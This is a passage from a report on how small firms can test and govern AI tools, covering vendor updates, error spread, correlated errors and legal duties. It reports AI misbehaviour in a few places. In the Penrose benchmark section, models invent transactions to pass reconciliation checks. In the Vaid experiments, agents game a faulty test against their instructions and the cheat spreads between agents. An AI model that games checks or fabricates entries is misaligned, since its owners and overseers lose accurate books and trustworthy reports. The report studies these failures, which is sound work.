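On 27 October 2026, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice on OpenAI's public status page, listed three API services as affected by a "potential issue" that the company was still investigating. A small firm would have had to know that its accounting software used 6.1 Sol to recognize that the notice might apply to it.

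Vendors can also be late to tell customers about a problem. From 5 August to 4 September 2025, a bug lowered the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers, and Anthropic's status page described it only after the fix (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). InfoQ (2025) reports that it was one of three faults that summer, all of which at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice the problems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

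### Rerunning known cases

A customer can look for these changes by rerunning a fixed set of cases with known answers. The wholesaler could keep 100 of the invoices from its first test and run them through the tool every month. Suppose the tool codes 98 correctly in April and 91 in May. The bookkeeper compares the two runs invoice by invoice and finds that eight answers are newly wrong and one is newly right.

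A tool that chooses its answers partly at random will give a few different answers even if nobody has changed it, but those answers should be about as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. If nobody had changed the tool, at least eight of nine differences would be newly wrong answers only about 2% of the time, so the owner has good reason to suspect an update and ask the vendor about it. Meanwhile, the bookkeeper can check more invoices by hand.

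Detecting a small decline takes more test cases. If accuracy falls by three percentage points, a set of 100 cases might show four answers newly wrong and one newly right. Chance alone would produce a split at least that bad 19% of the time. With 300 cases and the same rates, the split would be 12 to 3, and chance alone would produce one at least that bad about 2% of the time.

The test also has to resemble normal use. Anthropic's forgetting bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a customer who ran all the cases in one sitting would have missed it. As in the first test, the tool should not have learned from the invoices, or it may keep scoring well on them while getting worse on new ones. If the vendor doesn't offer a separate test account, the monthly check of 60 new invoices is the better protection.

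### Epic's sepsis model

Rerunning old cases shows whether a model has declined, but a bought model may never have been as good as its maker reported. Epic, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, sold a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although outsiders had published little about its accuracy. In a 2021 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019.

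Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so staff had to respond to about eight alerts to find one case. The model missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, two-thirds of all cases.

Part of the gap between Epic's figures and the Michigan results may come from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had developed the model using billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. The study also covered only one hospital system, so the model may have done better elsewhere. Still, a hospital that relied on Epic's figures could not have known which result to expect. In 2022, the health news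 site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

The wholesaler should also ask vendors how they define the terms in their claims. A vendor that advertises that its tool codes 98% of invoices correctly may be counting every code that customers left unchanged as correct. A shelf repair miscoded as goods for resale would then count as correct if nobody noticed the error.

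### Sharing the work of testing

Unlike Michigan, most small firms don't have researchers who could run such a test. Small banks have the same difficulty. They typically have few technical staff of their own and depend heavily on their core providers, according to the American Bankers Association's *ABA Banking Journal*. *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that executives at these banks want regulatory standards for the vendors they rely on for AI.

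One answer is to share the work or rely on someone else's:

| Arrangement | Who pays | What it examines | Does it cover accuracy on the firm's own task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several small banks review a vendor together | The banks | Whatever they agree on | Only if they test it on their own cases |
| A trade body recommends an adviser | Probably the members who hire the adviser | The vendor's offer and contract | Not usually |
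| An accountant organises a test among clients | The clients, in fees or staff time | The tool's results on their records | Partly |
| An auditor writes an assurance report | The vendor | The vendor's controls | Rarely |
| A certifier applies ISO/IEC 42001 | The vendor | How the vendor manages AI | No |

The 2023 guidance lets banks investigate vendors and negotiate with them as a group, but each bank still has to judge whether the findings fit its own use. The proposed replacement also mentions consortia, standard-setting bodies and outside auditors' work. There seems to be little evidence on how often small banks pool accuracy tests, as opposed to reviews of a vendor's finances or security.

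Trade bodies have started with vendor contracts. In January 2026, the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA, 2026) chose a consultancy to help its members assess vendors and negotiate better terms. *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* (Lucy, 2026) reports that the FDIC is in early talks about a body that would certify technology providers after voluntary checks. It isn't clear who would pay for certification or whether the checks would cover accuracy.

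Assurance reports and certificates are easier to obtain, because the vendor commissions one and can show it to every customer. The most common in America are System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, which accounting firms write. A SOC 1 report covers controls that matter for customers' financial statements, and a SOC 2 report covers security and, optionally, other subjects. One of these, whether the system processes data completely and accurately, is closest to what the wholesaler needs. But the auditor tests the vendor's controls and does not normally recode a sample of invoices.

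ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. Certification to the standard suggests that the vendor has a process for testing updates. It doesn't give the tool's error rate, so a certified vendor could still sell a tool that miscodes one invoice in ten. Under the 2023 guidance, banks should consider whether the scope of a report or certificate is relevant to the work they are buying, and a small firm should do the same.

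A test organised by an accountant would most closely match the wholesaler's own task. If 20 of the accountant's clients used the same software and each checked 50 invoices, each firm would spend 50 minutes, or about $33 at $40 an hour. A firm testing 300 invoices on its own would spend $200. If the tool made no errors on the 1,000 invoices, its average error rate across the 20 firms would probably be below about 0.3%.

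The average could still hide a problem at one firm. If the tool made ten errors on the group's 1,000 invoices and six were on the wholesaler's 50, the error rate would be 1% for the group and 12% for the wholesaler. Even if the tool made no errors on those 50, its error rate across all the wholesaler's invoices could be nearly 6%. The wholesaler would still need to test its own unusual invoices, but it could rely on the group to spot a bad update, since a three-point fall in accuracy would mean about 30 more errors. The clients wouldn't have to show each other their suppliers or prices, because the accountant needs only the number of right and wrong codes from each firm.

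## How errors in AI tools spread

A test shared among an accountant's clients could catch a bad update that affects all of them. It would probably miss a mistake that starts with one invoice at one firm, and that mistake can reach a tax office or a bank before anyone notices.

### One invoice through the wholesaler

Suppose the bookkeeper approves a $390 shelf repair that the tool has coded as goods for resale, and the tool learns from that approval. When the firm later buys new shelving from the same supplier, at $5,000 a month for a year, the tool codes those bills as goods too, and the miscoded total grows from $390 to about $60,000. Shelving is equipment, so if it lasts ten years, only about $6,000 of its cost belongs in the first year's accounts, and the ledger understates that year's profit by about $54,000.

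| Where the mistake goes | What it does there | Check in place | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Equipment appears as goods | Debits must equal credits, and payments must match the bank | The amounts are right and only the account is wrong |
| Later suggestions | The tool repeats the code | The bookkeeper approves each bill | A known supplier with its usual code looks normal |
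| Cash forecast | The tool expects the extra $5,000 a month to continue, so the 13-week balance is $15,000 too low | The owner compares receipts with the forecast | The error is in the payments |
| Tax return | The firm leaves out sales tax on the shelving | An accountant reads the yearly totals | $60,000 is 1.4% of the year's supplier invoices |
| Loan application | Profit of $180,000 appears as $126,000 | The lender compares the accounts with the tax return and bank statements | The return repeats the mistake, and the bank statements show only whom the firm paid |

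The tax error arises because American wholesalers can usually buy goods for resale without paying sales tax but owe it on things they buy for their own use. If the supplier didn't charge the tax and the rate is 7%, the wholesaler owes $4,200 that it doesn't report. Its income tax might still be correct by chance, since American firms can often deduct equipment in the year they buy it.

The loan could cost more. Suppose the loan payments would be $100,000 a year and the bank wants yearly profit to be at least 1.5 times that. The true ratio is 1.8, but the application shows 1.26, so the bank refuses. The bank may have validated its lending model thoroughly, and the model gives the correct answer for the numbers it receives, but nothing in the bank's records would point to a shelf repair.

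The bookkeeper has several chances to catch the mistake, because a $5,000 bill is among the 72 largest each month and the bookkeeper checks all of those. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers caught 31% of errors that they could spot only by applying a rule. At that rate, twelve independent checks would have a 99% chance of catching the mistake at least once. But the same person sees the same supplier and code each time, and each approval makes the next one seem more normal, so twelve checks may be little more likely than one to catch the mistake.

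When the bookkeeper finds a wrong code, they should correct the entry, search for the supplier's other invoices, and change the code the tool uses for that supplier, because the tool may still have the old example. This takes a few minutes after two months, but after a year it might also mean amending a tax return and explaining the change to a lender.

Errors that leave the totals right may be common. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026), a benchmark from the crypto accounting company Entendre Finance, tested whether 12 AI models could reproduce 118 entries that seven organisations had recorded for crypto-asset transactions. In each model's best of three attempts, the amounts were right 97.8% of the time on average, but the most important account was right only 56.3% of the time. The test is harder than the wholesaler's work, since a typical task offered 569 accounts.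 It also counts only the organisation's own choice as correct, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable alternatives. Still, the gap of more than 40 percentage points suggests that arithmetic checks would miss most of these models' errors.

### A year of bookkeeping by AI

Most accounting benchmarks give an AI separate tasks, so a mistake in one can't affect the next. In AccountingBench, which the company Penrose published in 2025, the models instead had to build on their own earlier work. Penrose sells accounting software, so it has an interest in what people think of general AI models as bookkeepers.

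Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) describes a test in which Penrose had AI models close the monthly books of a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, using a year of its records. Penrose compared the models' balances with those of a human accountant. After the first month, the strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant's figures. Every model accumulated errors over the following months, and overall balances ended up more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars.

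If an error of 1% a month had only added up, it would have reached about 12% in a year. The larger gap suggests that early mistakes made later ones more likely, and Penrose's description of the runs supports this. Models sometimes recorded transactions before they had understood the source data, then struggled to undo the entries and eventually gave up. These results come from only one company, though, and a firm with simpler books might have had a smaller gap.

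The models also had to pass reconciliation checks as they went. Penrose explained that some passed with very inaccurate books by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones until the totals agreed. Reconciliation works well against accidental mistakes, but it is much weaker when the system keeping the books can also create the entries that make them balance. The wholesaler's bookkeeper should therefore look at any adjusting entry the tool proposes near the end of a month, even a small one.

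These models date from 2025, and several generations have since replaced them. Nobody seems to have published a newer test that runs for months on the same books, so it is unknown how much the build-up has shrunk. The closest recent evidence is the benchmark by Benchek and colleagues, which shows each invented company at a single month-end. The best score rose from 56.4% in July 2026 to 71.5% by mid-November, when Gemini 4 Argon led, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. The November list has 100 tasks instead of 160, which may explain some of the rise, but the newer models are probably better.

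Benchek and colleagues examined 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models of July and found seven in which the model worked out a correct intermediate figure and later dropped or contradicted it. In another run, a model treated a report by a charity's programme director as written permission from a donor, and released $15,000 that the charity was supposed to hold back. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts. A firm that used such a model at every month-end could not assume that a good result in January meant a good one in February.

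Starting each month from figures that someone has confirmed can limit the build-up of errors. If an accountant checked the closing balances every month and the bookkeeper corrected them, an error of about 1% would have one month to grow instead of twelve. Monthly checks cost more than a yearly review, and many small firms don't pay for even a yearly review of any depth.

### Who checks a small firm's accounts

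An outside accountant can do three levels of work on a firm's financial statements. In a compilation, the accountant puts the owner's figures into the proper format with minimal checks. In a review, the accountant also asks questions and analyses whether the figures make sense. In an audit, the accountant also tests the figures in detail against evidence, such as by counting stock and checking what the firm owes. *Measurement Matters* (Barrios, Fujiy and colleagues, 2025) explains that private American companies typically have no general duty to be audited.

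Lisowsky and Minnis (2020), in *The Silent Majority*, used tax returns to study medium-sized and large private firms in the US and found that nearly two-thirds had no audited statements under standard American accounting rules. The data cover 91,000 firms between 2008 and 2010, with average revenue of $70 million, according to Chicago Booth's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting*. The wholesaler has less than a tenth of that revenue, and larger firms were more likely to have an audit, so the share of firms its size with an audit is probably even lower.

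A pseudonymous critic, Hur (2020), argues in *Irregularities in “The Silent Majority”* that American tax returns do not group parent companies and subsidiaries the way the study describes. If so, the percentage could be wrong, because a subsidiary may have no audit of its own even though its parent does.

A newer survey of 542 finance chiefs at private American firms, reported in Lugo's *CFOs Break the Silence*, gives a higher figure. Among firms that used the standard rules, 60% had an audit, 13% a review, 21% a compilation and 6% none of these. But only about 1.3% of the more than 42,000 people the researchers emailed gave usable answers, and finance chiefs with well-kept accounts may have been more willing to reply. Many firms with 25 staff also have no finance chief to ask.

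Cost is an obvious reason to choose a lower level of assurance. *Assurance level choice, CPA fees, and financial reporting benefits* (Badertscher, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that accountants' fees more than double with each step up from compilation to review to audit. If a compilation cost the wholesaler $3,000, a review would cost over $6,000 and an audit over $12,000.

British law exempts most small companies from audits. For financial years starting on or after 6 April 2025, a company can usually go without an audit if it meets two of three limits: turnover of up to £15 million, assets of up to £7.5 million and no more than 50 employees. The wholesaler would qualify. EU law lets each country decide whether to require audits of small companies.

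An audit might well have caught the shelving mistake. Auditors often concentrate on errors above about 5% of profit before tax, which for the wholesaler would be $9,000, and the mistake lowers profit by six times that amount. The original $390 would have been far below that threshold. But the auditor normally arrives after the year has ended, when the owner may already have used the figures for a loan, a price list and four quarterly forecasts.

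Lenders do not reliably catch a tool's accounting errors. Among firms with at least $20 million in revenue and $5 million in debt, 42% had no audited statements, and Chicago Booth's summary suggests that their lenders relied on collateral and past relationships instead. A lender may also ask the tax authority for a copy of the borrower's return, which shows whether the owner altered the return after filing it but not whether the tool miscoded the invoices behind it.

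### When many firms make the same mistake

When thousands of firms make independent mistakes, much of the harm averages out for anyone who deals with all of them, such as a lender or a tax office, because some firms report too much profit and others too little. If the firms use the same tool and it fails in the same direction everywhere, the errors add up instead. The result is aggregate model risk across many firms rather than within one.

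The effect can be calculated. Let σ be the standard deviation of one firm's error, meaning its typical size around the average, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two firms. Adding up n errors gives n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average error:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second term shrinks as the number of firms grows, but the first stays the same. If each firm's error consists of a part that all firms share and a part of its own, ρ is the shared part's portion of the variance. Here is the typical size of the average error when one firm's yearly profit is typically off by $10,000:

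| Correlation ρ | Average over 200 firms | Average over 10,000 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $707 | $100 (0.01σ) |
| 0.01 | $1,223 | $1,005 (0.10σ) |
| 0.1 | $3,233 | $3,164 (0.32σ) |
| 0.3 | $5,509 | $5,478 (0.55σ) |

If borrowers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a lender with 10,000 borrowers is hardly better protected than one with 200. Both are about as exposed as a lender with between three and four borrowers whose errors are independent. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any one firm's books, makes the average over 10,000 firms ten times as uncertain as it would be if their errors were independent.

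The wholesaler's own error is no larger in any of these rows, but other firms' errors could still raise its costs. If a shared fault made many firms' stock tools order too much of the same product in the same month, suppliers would run short and prices would rise. The wholesaler would then pay more even if its own tool had worked correctly.

The same reasoning applies to checks inside one firm. If three checks each miss 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If all three have the same blind spot, they miss up to 30%, as many as one check would alone. Now suppose the overlap is partial, so that 10% of errors are of a kind none of the three can catch and the rest of their misses are unrelated. Together they then miss about 11%, four times as many as if all their misses were unrelated. Before paying for a fourth check, an owner should ask what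 the existing ones have in common.

### Shared errors among AI models

Estimates of ρ for real AI tools so far come mostly from tests. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked at random among the wrong answers to a four-choice question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with a similar design had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

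Models from different developers sometimes make the same accounting errors. In tests by Benchek and colleagues, models from OpenAI and Meta both took a cost from the same wrong source and posted an incorrect entry. On a question about a new tenant, models from Anthropic and OpenAI both gave the floor area of one lease as the total for the whole company. But Claude Fable 5 fully solved 16 tasks that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 never solved in eight tries, and Muse Spark solved 18 that Fable 5 never did. A second model from another developer would therefore help on roughly a tenth of the tasks, but not on the 58% that no model fully solved.

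Firms that buy different products may also depend on the same supplier without knowing it. Two competing accounting programs, for example, may both run on a model from the same developer. In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) state that financial services depend heavily on a limited set of vendor models, and they propose building systems from varied components, but they don't measure the concentration. A fault at one accounting vendor could also affect a very large number of small firms, since Intuit's study of payment records covered 4.3 million users of its products.

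One can reasonably argue that shared faults matter less than they appear to. An invoice tool that learns from each firm's own entries will make different mistakes at different firms. Customers word their questions to a chatbot differently and act differently on the same advice, as the Kenyan entrepreneurs did with GPT-4. Some shared faults also push firms in opposite directions, so their effects partly cancel out.

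Variety of this kind does lower ρ, but the table shows that ρ would have to be well below 0.0001 for the errors of 10,000 firms to average out almost completely. A single fault that affects everybody, such as a program that reads every date in the wrong order, could push ρ above that level. Variety among users probably makes ordinary mistakes harmless to the wider economy, but it is much weaker protection against a bad update, which reaches every user whatever their settings. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for AI tools in use at small firms.

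### The Equifax scores

An error at one supplier has already affected several firms at once, although the best-known case involved ordinary software rather than AI. Equifax is one of the three large American credit bureaus, which supply lenders with credit scores and the data behind them. For about three weeks from mid-March 2022, a coding error on one of its older systems produced wrong figures for some consumers, such as the age of their oldest account or the number of recent credit applications. Equifax said that most scores did not change, but that just under 300,000 people had a score that moved by 25 points or more. The lenders that received wrong scores reportedly included JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo.

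These banks had inventories, validation teams and examiners. The wrong numbers came from outside the banks, not from their lending models, and a lender that waited for outcomes would have needed a year to see whether the loans went bad. An input check such as the population stability index might have detected the fault sooner, but only if the fault changed the share of applicants in each score band. If it raised some scores and lowered others, the shares could have stayed almost the same.

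A second bureau's data would have been a better check. American mortgage lenders usually obtain scores from all three bureaus and use the middle one. Suppose an applicant's scores are 700, 705 and 710, and a fault lowers Equifax's score from 705 to 680. The middle score falls to 700, an error of 5 points instead of 25. A lender that bought scores only from Equifax would have been off by the full 25 points. The three bureaus have much the same data on many borrowers, but they run separate software, so the fault at Equifax did not affect the other two scores.

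Equifax said only a small number of the affected people may have received a different lending decision. That seems plausible, since a 25-point shift matters only to someone near a cutoff. It also means that a single lender would have had little chance of discovering the fault by reviewing its own decisions.

### Cheating that spread between agents

Errors can also spread between AI agents, because one agent may read and copy another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code failed. The agent could report the fault, or it could cheat, against its instructions, by writing code just to pass the test.

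In the first experiment, which used a small OpenAI model, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Telling an agent that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests was enough to start the cheating. Of 68 agents working alone who were told this, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this and saw an empty record.

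Rejecting cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, an excellent result by the usual measure, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of 172 agents who saw it went on to cheat. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Rejected code still shows other agents a method that passes the test, which may be why so many used it.

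Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share stayed at 12%. In small teams without a warning, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number was 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

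The habit carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of the rest. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap nearly disappeared (39% compared with 32%). In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Clearing an agent's memory between tasks therefore seems to remove much of the effect.

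Because these experiments were controlled, they show that seeing the cheat caused the copying, but not how often this happens in offices. Every task was a programming problem with a planted fault, and in most of the experiments Vaid also planted the first cheat. The results depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, though Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival.

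If the wholesaler used several agents that shared a work log, the experiments suggest removing a bad entry from the log instead of leaving it marked "rejected". The firm would need to keep a copy somewhere the agents can't read, since the accountant may later want to know what happened.

### Modelled failures across many agents

There is still only theory about what would happen if thousands of firms ran agents on the same model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyzes the question mathematically. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve, but the views in the paper are their own, and they describe their numbers as illustrative.

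One approach starts with a single agent and adapts a formula that banks use for loan losses. Expected harm is the chance of a harmful action multiplied by the severity of the harm and by how much the agent can reach. Suppose a payment agent has a 1% chance each month of paying a fraudster, can reach $20,000, and the firm typically loses 80% of the money sent. The expected harm is then $160 a month.

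The monograph derives a minimum level of risk that remains however many agents run on one model. The ρ in the formula for average errors has the same effect, because it doesn't shrink as n grows. Nagaraj and Lee treat contagion between agents separately. If each failing agent makes 0.8 others fail on average, one failure leads to about five in total before the spread stops. If each makes more than one other fail on average, the failures can spread through much of the network. Keeping groups of agents apart can prevent this, but it doesn't help if they all run on the same faulty model.

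The monograph's strongest conclusion is that monitoring cannot remove the risk of irreversible harm and that only prevention works. This rests largely on the assumption that review can't stop an irreversible action before it happens, which may be true of agents that trade in milliseconds. At the wholesaler, review can stop a payment as long as the bookkeeper releases each one, because the money is still in the account when the bookkeeper reviews the payment. The conclusion would start to apply if the firm let the agent release payments on its own.

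Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting shared dependence on any single model before problems occur. A firm with 25 staff has no influence over how many others use its vendor's model, and it may not know which model that is. It can still reduce the last number in the formula. If its bank capped payments to newly changed account details at $5,000 a day, the expected harm from the payment agent would fall from $160 a month to about $40, provided someone noticed the first bad payment before the next day's payments went out.

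## Laws, courts and insurers in place of examiners

No government examiner asks the wholesaler how it tested its payment agent, but a legal duty, the threat of a lawsuit or an insurer's conditions could still give the owner reason to check the firm's AI. How strong these reasons are depends mainly on whom a mistake would hurt.

### Laws about decisions on people

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants or scoring a person's credit. Article 26 of the Act requires a firm that deploys such a system to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. The firm must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and suspend the system if it may endanger people's health, safety or rights. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules it already has under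 EU financial law, but a wholesaler would have to set up its own monitoring.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cooley explains that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. The duties will cover a system already on sale by the new date only if someone substantially modifies it. Small deployers get no exemption. Most of the Act's relief for small firms, such as simpler technical documents, helps those that build AI, although special caps on fines also help deployers.

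The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) already requires every deployer, whatever it uses AI for, to take measures to support its staff's "AI literacy", but it doesn't require deployers to guarantee any particular level. If the wholesaler were in Europe, spending an hour showing the bookkeeper the invoice tool's usual mistakes would probably do much to meet this requirement.

The EU's list of high-risk AI uses does not include bookkeeping, cash forecasts or stock orders, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive. The Commission opened the draft for comment on 19 May, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Under the draft, even a credit decision falls outside the list if the system assesses a company by its accounts.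 A wholesaler could use AI to decide which shops may pay 30 days late without having to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, if the tool uses only business data. If it also used a shopkeeper's personal credit history, it could count as high-risk.

Colorado's first AI act, passed in 2024, was closer to bank practice. It would have required many deployers to run a risk-management programme and assess the impact of each high-risk system, though it exempted most firms with fewer than 50 employees from both duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) recounts that the governor called the act complex, companies objected and the AI developer xAI sued. In May 2026, before the act took effect, the state replaced it with a law that drops both duties.

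Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers software that uses personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's job, education, housing, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. The deployer must tell people it uses such software and explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days. It must also let them correct wrong data, offer human review where commercially reasonable, and keep records for three years, but it doesn't have to measure how often the software is wrong.

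Colorado's definition of human review resembles effective challenge in banks. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, have enough information to understand the output and be willing to depart from it. But the reviewer doesn't have to be independent, so an owner who chose a hiring tool and likes it could review its rejections.

The new law has no exemption for small firms, so it covers more of them than the old law did but requires less of each. Enforcement will probably be light. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 and assumed it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee, or roughly 800 hours. Until 2030, a firm usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act.

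California's privacy rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027, but only to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) puts the revenue threshold at about $28 million a year, nearly five times the wholesaler's sales. A smaller firm is covered if it handles data on at least 100,000 people or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such data. The rules also exclude a tool if a person who understands its output considers other information and has the power to change the decision. In the EU, adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself stop a system from being high-risk.

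California has separate employment rules, in force since October 2025, for employers with five or more staff. They prohibit hiring tools that discriminate unlawfully and require employers to keep the related records for four years. They don't require bias testing, but a court can consider whether an employer did any, which gives even a small firm a reason to test.

| Use of AI | EU | Colorado | California |
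|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices, cash forecasts and stock orders | Staff literacy only | No duty under the new law | No duty under these rules |
| Judging a company's credit from its accounts | Staff literacy only, under the draft guidelines | No duty under the new law | No duty under these rules |
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Notice, explanation, review and records from 1 January 2027 | Employment rules apply now; privacy rules exempt a firm this size |

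If the wholesaler bought a tool to rank 40 applicants for a driver's job, the wholesaler could have duties under all three legal systems, depending on where it operates. It would have almost no such duties for its invoice tool, even though that tool handles $4.2 million a year.

### Two settlements with bank-like controls

Regulators can also impose controls on a single company after something goes wrong. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, did this to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had not tracked how often it was wrong, and had let staff follow or accuse innocent customers. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts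 for a single person's image at over 130 stores across the country.

One supplier stated in its contract that it did not promise the technology was accurate. The FTC treated this as a reason for Rite Aid to do its own testing. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had tried the technology in a limited number of stores.

Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, an online student lender, in July 2025. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its lending models for unfair results. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the attorney general said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest denied wrongdoing.

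| Control | Rite Aid | Earnest |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Accuracy tests before use and at least once a year, in realistic conditions | Regular tests of its lending models for unfair outcomes |
| Inventory and records | A written assessment of each biometric security system | An inventory of its models, with records of their design and testing |
| Monitoring | Regular checks for harm, and a shutdown if the company can't control the risk | Continuing review by an oversight team, with reports to the attorney general |

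Rite Aid also had to stop using facial recognition in its security systems for five years. The testing programme applied to its other biometric security systems, and to facial recognition if the company resumed using it after the ban.

A bank's model risk officer would recognise most of these controls. The orders show that such practices can be legally required of a shop or an online lender, but not yet that they work there. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so its order will probably never show whether they do.

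Both cases also began with harm to members of the public, who could complain. The wholesaler's suppliers might complain about late payments, but nobody outside the firm would know that its cash forecast was wrong. An FTC order binds only the company it names, and the owner of a firm with 25 staff may never hear of it. The cases are more likely to influence large retailers and lenders, whose lawyers keep track of such orders.

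### Who pays for a wrong answer

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to the tribunal, Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt reasonable care and had not taken enough care to make the chatbot accurate, and that he had reasonably relied on the answer. The tribunal saw no reason why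 he should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada, but a business would find its reasoning hard to argue against. If the wholesaler put a chatbot on its website and the chatbot promised a shop 10% off a $5,000 order, the wholesaler might have to honour the $500 discount. That would be a good reason to test the chatbot on questions about prices and returns.

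The wholesaler's current chatbot answers its own employees. If it gives the owner bad tax advice, the wholesaler bears the loss. The owner can't recover that loss by suing the firm, and the supplier's contract probably limits what the supplier would pay. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* therefore gives the firm a reason to check what it tells customers, but not what its tools tell the owner.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, was brought against a supplier, Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and that it discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

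In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that it acted as an agent of employers, who had allegedly handed it the task of rejecting candidates, traditionally done by people. She dismissed the separate theory that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she preliminarily approved a nationwide group claim by applicants aged 40 or over who had applied since September 2020. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates or whether Workday owes anyone money.

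If the agency theory succeeds, it could make suppliers more careful, because job applicants never agreed to the limit on liability in the supplier's contract with the employer. Employers would still be responsible for their own discrimination. Colorado similarly divides fault between the supplier and the deployer in discrimination cases and voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. The agency theory is unlikely to help a wholesaler whose accounting software makes a mistake, however, because the wholesaler accepted the supplier's terms.

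### What insurers cover and check

Most small American firms that buy liability insurance have a general policy, which covers injuries and property damage the business causes and certain harms from its advertising, such as copying a slogan. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One excludes all of these harms if they arise from generative AI, and another excludes only the advertising and similar injuries. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for policies that protect managers and professionals, and it applies to almost any use of AI.

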